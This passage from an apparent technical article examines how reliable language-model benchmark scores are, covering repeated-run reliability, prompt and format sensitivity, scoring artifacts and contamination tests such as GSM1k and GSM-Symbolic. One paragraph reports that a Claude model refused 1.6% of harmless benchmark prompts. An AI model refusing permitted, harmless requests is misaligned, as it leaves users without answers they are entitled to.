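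The variants are also less interchangeable than the design intends. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts together. The team had checked that family by hand and found no fault in it. Something about that prompt seems to make it harder for models, even though the logic is the same.

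About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, which sorted the errors by cause, was also one of the models under test, but Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and got 72%. Many of the mistakes were small, with 40% off by one or wrong in a single element.

Extra reasoning helped much more on text tasks than on vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. On the 315 candidate originals, people were instead most accurate on vision tasks and least accurate on mathematical ones.

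On the originals that made it into the benchmark, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, below the top models' pass@1. Nobody asked people to answer a whole family four times, but if their errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, they would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. A low family pass^4 therefore doesn't show that a model is less reliable than a person, except perhaps on images.

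A few runs failed for reasons other than a wrong answer. Only Anthropic's models refused any prompts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.6% of its runs. Because one refusal can make a whole family count as failed, these refusals lowered the model's score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the prompts are harmless, which is reasonable for a measure of whether users get an answer. Counting refusals, cut-off replies and harness errors as correct would swap only three pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

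### Prompts that had already tripped a panel of models

While writing the prompts, the team tried each original four times on five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. It kept a prompt only if at least one model failed at least once. For the variants, it applied the same rule to a panel that also included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. This rule stops the benchmark from being so easy that every model gets full marks. But because the prompts are not a random sample of easy questions, a family pass^4 of 80% is a poor measure of how often a model fails on ordinary easy requests, where the failure rate is probably much lower.

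Selection also affects comparisons between developers. The panel for the variants had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Suppose each developer's models share 100 weaknesses that other developers' models don't have, and each model has a 30% chance of failing on each one during the trial. Three models would expose about 66 of them (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657), and one model would expose about 30. The finished benchmark would then contain about 66 prompts that are hard for Gemini, 66 for Claude and 30 for GPT, even though the three developers' models were equally good to begin with. If later models inherit some of these weaknesses, OpenAI's will look better than they should.

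OpenAI's models take first, second, fourth and sixth place, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the panel. Kelly and colleagues point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting the prompts. Those 16 therefore weren't tested on questions chosen because they had failed them, but a new Claude or Gemini model may still resemble its predecessors. Better evidence against a large effect is that models from different developers often fail the same prompt within a family. Shared weaknesses would enter the benchmark whichever company's models were on the panel.

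The error bars don't account for the effect of selection, because they only show how the scores would vary with more families chosen in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 18.7 points over Claude Fable 5.2 is too large to be chance, but part of it could come from how the families were selected. Comparing Google with Anthropic is safer, since each had three models on the panel, and comparing models from one developer is safer still. A company that wants to choose between developers could write its own easy prompts, keep them all whether or not any model fails, and run each one several times. Most would probably be too easy to separate the models, so the company would need many more than 544.

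## Rerunning the same questions under other valid settings

A tester can find out how much a score depends on the prompt, the order of the options or the scoring rule by changing these settings while keeping the questions and the model fixed. Repeated runs can't show this because the settings stay the same in every run.

### The procedure

The tester begins by listing the settings that an honest evaluator could defend, ideally before seeing any scores. The easiest way is to write down a few reasonable values for each choice the benchmark leaves open. A multiple-choice test might use letters or digits as labels, several orders of the options, several wordings of the instruction, and generation or likelihood scoring. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes one prompt with three worked examples and another that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The tester leaves out settings known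 to be faulty, such as a five-token limit for a reasoning model.

The tester then runs every combination of these values on the same items with the same model weights. Four wordings and six option orders make 24 runs, and another choice with two values would double that. If that is too many runs, a random sample of the combinations gives a good estimate of the average score but can miss the combinations where the model scores lowest. Ten random combinations have a 65% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth, and 22 have a 90% chance.

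For each item and setting, the log should record whether the answer was right, wrong or unreadable. Totals alone hide a lot, since a model can get the same score in two settings by getting different items right. Suppose a model answers five questions about capitals in four settings:

| Item | Letters | Digits | Shuffled options | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | right | right | right | right |
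| Kenya | right | right | right | wrong |
| Canada | right | wrong | right | right |
| Turkey | right | right | wrong | right |
| Australia | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Score** | **80%** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |

Four measures follow from this table:

- The mean score over the settings is 65%.
- The worst-setting score is 60%.
- The range, which some papers call the spread, is the best score minus the worst, or 20 points.
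- The accuracy under every setting is 20%, because France is the only item the model always gets right. This figure can never exceed the worst-setting score, and it is often much lower because each setting can break different items.

With several models, the tester can also count how many pairs of models change order between two settings. Twelve models form 66 pairs. If a share *r* of the pairs changes order and there are no ties, then

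Kendall's τ = 1 − 2*r*

where τ is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if no pair changes order, 0 if half of them do, and −1 if the ranking is completely reversed.

Chance error also lowers the worst score and widens the range, for the same reason that the best of several Arena variants scores too high. If each score has a run-to-run standard error of 2 points, scores from ten settings will span about 6 points on average even if the model does equally well under all of them. To check whether a range is larger than chance would produce, the tester can run one setting ten times and compare the range of those scores with the range across settings.

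### Early studies of formats and wordings

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the format of prompts while keeping the instruction and worked examples the same. Their rules generated equivalent formats by changing capitals, spaces, separators and numbering style, so that "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE" followed by a line break. With just ten random formats per task, the median range in accuracy was 7.5 points, and on one task LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points.

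The best formats for one model were often poor for another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the trailing model would lead by at least 2 points in a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Sclar and colleagues also found a cheap way to estimate the range. Their program tests formats on small batches of items, running more batches for the formats that look best, and then does the same for those that look worst. For GPT-3.5, it searched 320 formats on each of 53 tasks for less than $10 per task on average, and found a median range of 6.4 points.

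*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction, collecting about 6.5 million answers. GPT-3.5 wrote thousands of paraphrases, and the researchers removed the bad ones by hand. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% on average and raised that of a larger one by 46%. On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, the researchers found two wordings that reversed the ranking of most pairs of models.

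They recommend that a company building one application compare models by their best scores across prompts, and that a developer whose model has to work with many people's prompts compare average scores. The choice can change the result. On one benchmark, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based ones with the best prompts but scored lower on average.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) reports that when Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) altered the evaluation setup of a public leaderboard, models moved by several ranks.

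### Twelve models under 26 settings

Parupudi ran the full procedure on 12 open chat models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The test had 3,679 four-option items, with 1,000 each from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of common-sense sentence completion) and 679 from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. Each model answered every item in 26 settings, for a total of more than a million recorded results.

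Twenty-four of the settings combine four prompt templates with six option orders and use generation scoring. The other two use likelihood scoring with short prompts that contain the question but not the options. Every run used temperature 0 and no worked examples. The reference setting, which defines the leaderboard, uses lettered options in their original order.

| Model | Reference score | Lowest | Highest | Right in all 26 settings |
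|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% | 3.7% |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% | 19.6% |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% | 21.5% |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% | 12.2% |

The top model on the leaderboard, gemma4-31b, had the widest range, at 58 points, and Mixtral-8x7b, in 11th place, had the narrowest, at 18.5 points. On average across the 12 models, 85% of the answers that were right in the reference setting were wrong in at least one other setting.

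Four models came first in at least one setting, but two of them only just did:

| Settings | First place | Winning score | Lead in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with periods (6) | gemma4-31b | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses (6) | gemma4-31b | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| Digits (6) | qwen3-14b | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Longer instruction, letters (6) | gemma4-31b 4 times, qwen3-14b twice | 74–75% | 7–27 |
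| Likelihood scoring (2) | llama3.3-70b once, mixtral-8x7b once | 61% | 1 and 3 |

The average τ between the reference ranking and the others was 0.42, so changing the setting reversed about 29% of the 66 model pairs on average. Close pairs were the least stable. Gemma4-12b led qwen3-14b by 0.1 points in the reference setting but trailed it in 21 of the 26 settings. Mixtral-8x7b, which led llama3.2-3b by 8.2 points, stayed ahead in every setting.

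Parupudi varied each of the three choices separately and counted the items that a model always got right. In the reference setting, the models got 75% of items right on average. That share fell to 60% when an item had to be right under every option order, 40% under every generation template and 31% under every scoring method. Changing the scoring method lowered the share most for nine of the 12 models, even though more variants give an item more chances to fail and scoring method had only three, compared with six for option order.

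Parupudi concludes that the data do not establish the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 settings or wrong in all 26. Each of the 11 pairs of neighbours had between 72 and 336 items that were stable for both models. On those items, five pairs had identical results, four differed on one item, and two had differences that cancelled out. On average, about 96% of a lead therefore came from items whose result changed with the setting for at least one of the two models. The share was lowest, at 67%, for gemma4-12b's lead of 0.1 points over qwen3-14b.

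### Objections to the 26-setting experiment

Requiring success in all 26 settings gives low scores almost automatically. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each item right in each setting, independently, it would get only 26% of the items right in all of them (0.95²⁶). Real results are not independent, but adding settings can still only lower the score. The 3.7% for gemma4-31b is therefore a poor estimate of what the model knows, and isn't comparable with a score from a test with five settings.

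A more serious problem is that the comparison on stable items drops most items that one model reliably answers correctly and the other answers at random. Suppose model A is right on an item in every setting, while model B answers at random and is right in about a quarter of them. A is clearly better on this item, but the comparison leaves it out because it isn't stable for B. A model answering at random has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong in all 24 generation settings. The two models' agreement on the remaining items is therefore unsurprising.

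Parupudi considers a related objection, that fragile items may just be hard, and replies that items a model always gets wrong count as stable, and that fragility correlates with how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. This reply doesn't cover items on which a model guesses. The paper acknowledges that few items are stable for both models and says it isn't claiming that the models are equally capable. A fairer comparison would take the share of settings in which each model gets an item right, average it over the items, and apply the paired method used in ordinary model comparisons. Anyone can do this from the published records.

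The results also mix wrong answers with unreadable ones. Each model could write only eight tokens, and a reply without a recognizable letter or digit counted as wrong. Some replies may have earned or lost a point by accident, because the program converted each reply to capitals and looked for a standalone letter from A to D. The article in "This is a question about" would therefore count as option A. The best score with digits was about 25 points lower than the best score with plain letters. Digits are unlikely to make the questions that much harder, so formatting failures may explain part of the drop. Parupudi lists separating wrong answers from unreadable ones as future work, and the published records already include the number of unreadable replies for each item.

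Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, did separate them, testing four models on seven question-answering tasks with five ways of requesting the answer. The average range in accuracy across the five was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. When the prompt asked for an answer in JSON, a common data format, Phi-4 usually began with a code-block marker that the prompt had forbidden. The scorer could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies to that prompt, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Across all the tests, a drop of 10 points in the share of readable replies went with a drop of about 8 points in accuracy. The limit of 24 tokens per reply probably made this worse, especially for the prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer.

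Finally, the two likelihood settings differ from the reference in their prompts as well as their scoring rule, because they don't show the options. Some multiple-choice questions make little sense without them ("Which of the following is true?"). Biderman and colleagues used likelihood scoring throughout, and showing the options still changed Mistral-7B's score on ARC Challenge by 22 points. The experiment therefore can't establish that the scoring rule matters more than the prompt. To test this, it would have to keep the lettered prompt and score the letters with both rules.

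Those two settings probably account for gemma4-31b's 30.6% as well. The model got the same 41% of the items right under all four generation templates in the original option order, so it scored at least 41% under each. Parupudi defends likelihood scoring as the default in widely used evaluation code, but accepts that readers who reject it for chat models can drop the two settings and will see a smaller effect.

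One result holds even without them. Gemma4-31b won all 12 settings of the two plain lettered templates, and qwen3-14b won all six settings with digit labels, by margins too large to be explained by a few items. A leaderboard with digit labels would have had a different winner, even if part of the reason is that some models handle digits badly.

### Does the scorer exaggerate the effect?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared the usual scoring methods with a model judge that had the answer key. On ARC Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and the judge graded them, the standard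 deviation fell to half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a carefully written program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave rankings as consistent as the judge's.

The results are less reassuring on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. It reached 0.90 after the team added three commercial models, but models that differ more in ability are easier to rank consistently. When people graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of the questions. Its average barely moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Better scoring can therefore make the average stable while many individual answers still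 depend on the prompt.

This matters more to someone who needs an answer to one question than to someone comparing averages. It also explains how a model can have a narrow range but low accuracy under every setting.

### Shortened benchmarks

Running a large benchmark in many settings is expensive, so developers build short versions, often from the most discriminating items, which strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. About 100 such items can reproduce the scores and ranks of a full benchmark, but Parupudi points out that researchers have checked this in only one setting.

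In the 26-setting experiment, the most discriminating items were also more fragile than average. Parupudi measured an item's discrimination as the correlation between the models' results on it and their overall scores, and its fragility as the share of the 12 models whose result on it changed between settings. Fragility averaged 96% for the 100 most discriminating items and 85% for the whole benchmark. The correlation between discrimination and fragility was 0.28.

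Some correlation is inevitable, because an item that every model gets right in every setting has no fragility and also doesn't distinguish between models. A developer who removed all the fragile items would be left with a test that hardly separated the models.

The effect on the leaderboard was modest. Four models could reach first place on the full benchmark, compared with an average of 5.1 on 100 random items and 5.7 on 100 discriminating ones. Most of the increase therefore came from using fewer items. The figure of 5.7 is imprecise because results from 12 models can't rank 3,679 items finely. Only 36 items were clearly above the cutoff for the top 100, and 102 were tied for the remaining 64 places.

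A tester can check a short version of a benchmark by running it and the full version in a few different settings. If the two rank models in the same order in the reference setting but not in the others, the short version is a poor substitute for the full one in a robustness test.

### Prompt sensitivity in reasoning models

Models that reason before they answer seem much less sensitive to the prompt. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, with reasoning effort set to high, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With 198 questions, differences of this size could be due to chance, and the scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same. Epoch AI could have missed an effect of a few points, but found no sign of anything like gemma4-31b's 58-point range.

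*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on a larger sample of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Each model received every question with three different prompts: a bare request for the answer, instructions to act as an expert instructor and reason in set steps, and an order to reply with only a letter. No model's overall accuracy changed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 stayed between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Shuffling the answer options made no significant difference either.

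A better prompt could hardly have raised scores this close to 100%, though a bad one could have lowered them. The weaker models are more informative. QwQ-32B stayed at 93%, and two small models that scored around 60% moved by no more than 1.5 points. One of those small models had moved from 53% to 70% on a separate test of 77 questions, a statistically significant change that disappeared in the larger sample.

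When Ku shuffled the answer options, the two small models switched between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions, about equally in both directions. Random variation, rather than option order, could account for most of these switches, because when the models answered the same unchanged questions five times, they gave the same answer every time on only 35% to 45% of them.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reach a less favourable conclusion about leading models. They modified the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and reported, for each kind of change, the drop under its most harmful version. These are the average drops in points:

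| Model | Extra symbols or spaces around the prompt | Typos and other changes to words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Adding extra symbols and spaces is the closest of these tests to a change of setting, and the two commercial models did well on it. Their scores fell more when the change affected the words of the question, which is a different kind of test. The figures are somewhat too high because each is the worst of several results, and the team ran each test only once.

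Ku let GPT-5 reason, while Romanou and colleagues kept its reasoning to a minimum. This may explain part of the difference between their results, but probably not all of it. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step about questions with damaged wording, its average loss fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

The leading models in these three studies all date from 2025. For a newer reasoning model, a small check with three or four prompts is a sensible start, and a full grid is worth running if scores vary more across those prompts than across repeated runs of the same prompt. Base models and chat models that answer without reasoning first need the full grid from the start.

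### Choosing a default setting

A tester who runs many settings still has to choose one for the main result, or for later runs when the full set is too expensive. The setting with the highest score may suit only one model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) trained models on one prompt template per dataset, and the best template was the same for different models on only about 30% of the datasets.

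*LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares vision-language models with children on cognitive tasks, used a more cautious rule. Its developers compared prompts by the accuracy of whichever model did worst on each, and favoured the prompt where that accuracy was highest. A short prompt with a JSON answer came out best on four of six tasks. They also checked that the scorer could read more than 95% of replies from all but the smallest models. An elaborate "expert" prompt would have been unfair, because on one task it raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 12.7 points and lowered that of a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family by 20.3 points.

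This rule protects weak models from a prompt they can't handle, but it can give the weakest model too much influence. It also doesn't test whether the resulting scores distinguish good models from bad ones.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* tests this more directly, for base models still in training. It scores each setting by three criteria:

- Scores should rise as training continues. The measure is the rank correlation between the amount of training data and the score.
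- The best model should be clearly above chance. The measure is its lead over random guessing, divided by the typical variation among a model's last five checkpoints (saved versions).
- The order of the models should stay similar from one checkpoint to the next. The measure is the average τ between successive rankings.

The study ranked the settings on each of the three criteria and averaged the ranks. It used 26 small models, which differed only in their training data, and 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. It then repeated the analysis with three larger models.

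At both model sizes, five worked examples were better than none, and several prompts were better than one. The choice between the mean and the maximum over the prompts made little difference overall. For the small models, hiding the options and scoring the answer texts was much better than listing lettered options, but this advantage shrank for the larger models. Counting right answers was the worst measure for small models, because a model can become steadily more confident in the right answer for a long time before ranking that answer first. The probability of the right answer shows this progress earlier.

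A developer who chooses a poor setting can make an expensive mistake. Two of the study's settings ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, with 12 of the 15 pairs reversed (τ = −0.6), and the training data that looked best under one setting looked worst under the other.

The study acknowledges that a setting could do well on all three criteria and still measure only a narrow skill, and that its results for larger models are only suggestive because it tested just three. Testers of finished commercial models have no checkpoints to compare, but they can adapt the method by deciding in advance what a good setting should do, such as produce readable replies from every model and similar rankings on two halves of the items. They can then choose the default setting using a few models outside the final comparison, so that the models being compared don't influence the choice.

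## Changing the questions while testing the same skill

Repeating runs or changing settings leaves the questions the same, so a model that has memorized the answers can still pass. To find out whether it has the skill, a tester has to change the questions. Larger changes make memorized answers less useful, but they also make it harder to be sure that the new questions test the same skill at the same difficulty.

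The table lists the usual changes, from the smallest to the largest.

| Change | A drop suggests that the model | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors or a paraphrase | depends on the exact wording | the new wording is unclear |
| New names and numbers from a template | has learned this problem but not the method | the new numbers are harder to work with |
| An added irrelevant fact | can't tell which facts matter | the fact does matter on a fair reading |
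| Translation | is weaker in the second language | the translation is poor |
| New items written to the same specification | has seen the old items, or many like them | the new items are harder |
| Data from another source or period | can't apply the skill in other conditions | the new data test a different skill |

A drop in score after translation is weak evidence of memorization, because a model may understand the science but not the Portuguese. A steady score doesn't rule out memorization either, since a model may recognize a well-known question in any language. Data from after a model's training ended are a better test because the model can't have memorized them, though this year's exam may be harder than last year's.

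### Checking the answer key and the difficulty

A changed item needs two checks. The answer key must still be right, and the item must not have become harder by accident. Take this problem:

*Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 15 of the pencils to her brother. How many of them does she have left?*

The answer is 4 × 12 − 15 = 33.

The first change turns the problem into a template with *a* boxes of *b* pencils, of which Maya gives away *c*. The answer key becomes the formula *ab* − *c*, and the template needs a rule that *c* can't exceed *ab*. With 7 boxes of 38 pencils and 89 given away, the formula gives the correct answer, 177, but the problem now requires carrying and borrowing, which the original didn't. With 3 boxes of 13 and 14 given away, the answer is 25 and the arithmetic is about as easy as in the original.

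The second change adds a fact, such as "Five of the pencils are red," which leaves the answer at 33. "Five of the pencils are broken" is a worse choice, because a sensible person might leave out the broken ones and answer 28. If the answer key still has 33, the test will mark a reasonable answer wrong.

The third change is a new problem with the same specification, one multiplication and one subtraction with small numbers: *A cinema has 6 rows of 11 seats, and 24 people sit down. How many seats are empty?* The answer is 42. The arithmetic is as easy as in Maya's problem, but nobody gives anything away, so the solver has to work out that the problem calls for subtraction. It's hard to tell by looking whether that makes the problem more difficult, so the tester has to try both versions on people, or on models that can't have seen either.

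### ImageNetV2: lower scores in almost the same order

The best-known test with newly collected data comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the first. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in roughly the same period, and hired workers on the same platform to check them with the same instructions.

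Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images, by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which had started the boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

The obvious suspect was overfitting, since researchers had spent years tuning their models on the same test images. To check this, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

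old score − new score = (old score − *A*) + (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − new score)

where *A* is the model's true accuracy on all images of the old kind and *B* is its true accuracy on all images of the new kind. The first part is the effect of tuning on the test set. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of image. The third is chance error, which with 10,000 images is only about 1 point.

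Comparing many models can separate the effects of tuning and difficulty, which a single model's drop can't. Later models had been through more years of tuning, so if tuning were the cause, their scores should have dropped more. They dropped slightly less. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. The remaining explanation is difficulty, and Recht and colleagues could recover almost exactly the original scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images. So a careful attempt to copy a test can lower every model's score by 11 points or more without any memorization, because the new items are slightly harder.

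### GSM1k: new problems for an old test

Language models are trained on data from the internet, where the benchmarks are too, so that data can include test items or their answers. This problem, called contamination, mostly didn't affect the ImageNet models.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for its effects on GSM8K by having people write a new version, GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Only 1,419 problems passed, which suggests how often a new answer key can be wrong or a question unclear, even in school arithmetic. A quality audit and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers left 1,205.

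The team also checked whether GSM1k was as hard as GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models released too early to have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both, but models that old solve so few of these problems that a difference in difficulty would be hard to detect.

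The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Most Phi and Mistral models scored lower, whatever their size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The models with lower scores could still do the arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

If memorization caused the drops, the models with the largest drops should also assign unusually high probability to the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate relationship of this kind, with exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops gave GSM8K a fairly low probability. Its training used a second model that graded reasoning steps, and the team suspects that this grader passed on information about the solutions. The Llemma models gave GSM8K a high probability and had a few of its problems in their published training data, but their scores hardly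 dropped. The size of a drop is therefore not a reliable measure of direct contamination.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on the new problems. The company is unlikely to have removed the old problems from the training data for that model alone. More plausibly, a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

The team kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025. It is no longer a fresh test for models trained after the release.

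### GSM-Symbolic: 50 versions of each problem

Writing new problems by hand is slow. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used templates instead, generating 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems. They tested 25 models on these 5,000 questions. They also made a set called GSM-NoOp, in which each problem has an extra fact that shouldn't affect the answer. These are some of the results:

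| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names did. In the best-known question with an irrelevant fact added, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models of the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

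### Objections to GSM-Symbolic, and the replies

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reanalysed the published results in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Their first objection is that the variation between the 50 sets of questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found striking, could be due to chance. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. But if a model has an 82% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, its best and worst scores across 50 such sets will differ by about 17 points.

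Their second objection is that most of the drops are too small to be statistically significant. When they tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference between the original problems and the new versions. Three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because the published table appears to contain a copying error. It gives the Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b base models exactly the same scores on the new versions as their chat-trained counterparts, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 and 13 points. Ivanova and colleagues did find weak evidence of a general drop when they analyzed all the models together.

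The third objection is that the new questions may be harder because they use larger numbers. In the GSM-Symbolic paper's example template, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, compared with 62 in the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models make addition mistakes and used those error rates to predict how much the larger numbers would lower accuracy on this problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted loss was 4.5 points, close to its actual drop of 5.9 points on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8b, the predicted loss was only 0.8 points.

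In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to both the statistical and the difficulty objections. Their test had found that the 50 new scores differed from the original score for most models, but it treated the original score as exact, even though it came from only 100 questions. They accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. In their view, a model that truly understood a problem would get a renamed version right whenever it got the original right, so there should be almost no random variation. That is a reasonable standard for robustness, and Gemma2-9b failed it. But a model can fail it by getting some renamed versions wrong and others newly right, even if its average doesn't drop and it hasn't memorized anything.

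On difficulty, they reply that the numbers are still small enough for the models to handle. When they checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Errors add up over a solution, so with four equations per problem, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic could therefore explain about 2 points of the model's 7.9-point drop, but probably not all of it.

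The critics' test also had a weakness: it lost the precision of a paired comparison by treating the original and new questions as unrelated, although each new question is a version of an original. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical analysis that accounts for the shared templates. Eight of the 20 models' scores changed significantly, compared with about one expected by chance if there were no effect.

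Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the numbers in the new questions tend to be larger. Once they allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. This shows that the templates were not neutral, but it doesn't prove that the effect was zero, since a smaller effect is harder to detect. For phi-2, the effect also disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that it had interpreted the problems correctly but miscalculated. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

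The drop on GSM-NoOp is too large for these objections. Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for all 25 models.

### Which findings hold for newer models?

The drop in scores from adding irrelevant facts has held up worst. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where the original team worked, had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant facts for the templated questions, 945 of which were usable. At first the drops were about as large as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked each fact and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. One rejected fact was that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's 3-pointers as 2-pointers, which could change the score. On the remaining 117 questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was significant.

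GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because it is the same model that lost 32 points in 2024, so its improvement must come from the questions rather than from progress in AI. But using a language model to check the questions may remove exactly those that models get wrong for no good reason, because a fact that misleads one model is likely to mislead another. Human checkers would avoid this problem. Ambiguity also can't explain every failure in the original study, since smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

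New names and numbers alone now make little difference to strong models. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, tested 14 models and settings on several kinds of changed GSM8K problems, running each question at least five times. They also had language models rewrite problems with a different story but the same numbers and answer, so that a plague infecting people might become a rumour spreading among them. Two people checked every rewrite. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for four of the models:

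| Model | Paraphrase | New story, same numbers | New names and numbers | New story, names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −0.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.8 | −3.5 | −0.9 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning | −2.0 | −4.7 | −2.2 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.1 | −6.8 | −3.4 | −9.7 |

The drops for new stories come partly from how the team chose the questions. The team tested each rewrite on three other models and kept it automatically if at least one failed. If all three solved it, the team kept it only if its wording was neither too similar to the original nor too different. The original problems went through no such filter, so the rewrites would be harder on average even if changing the story had no effect. With the strictest filter, which removed every rewrite that all three models solved, the average relative drop reached about 28%.

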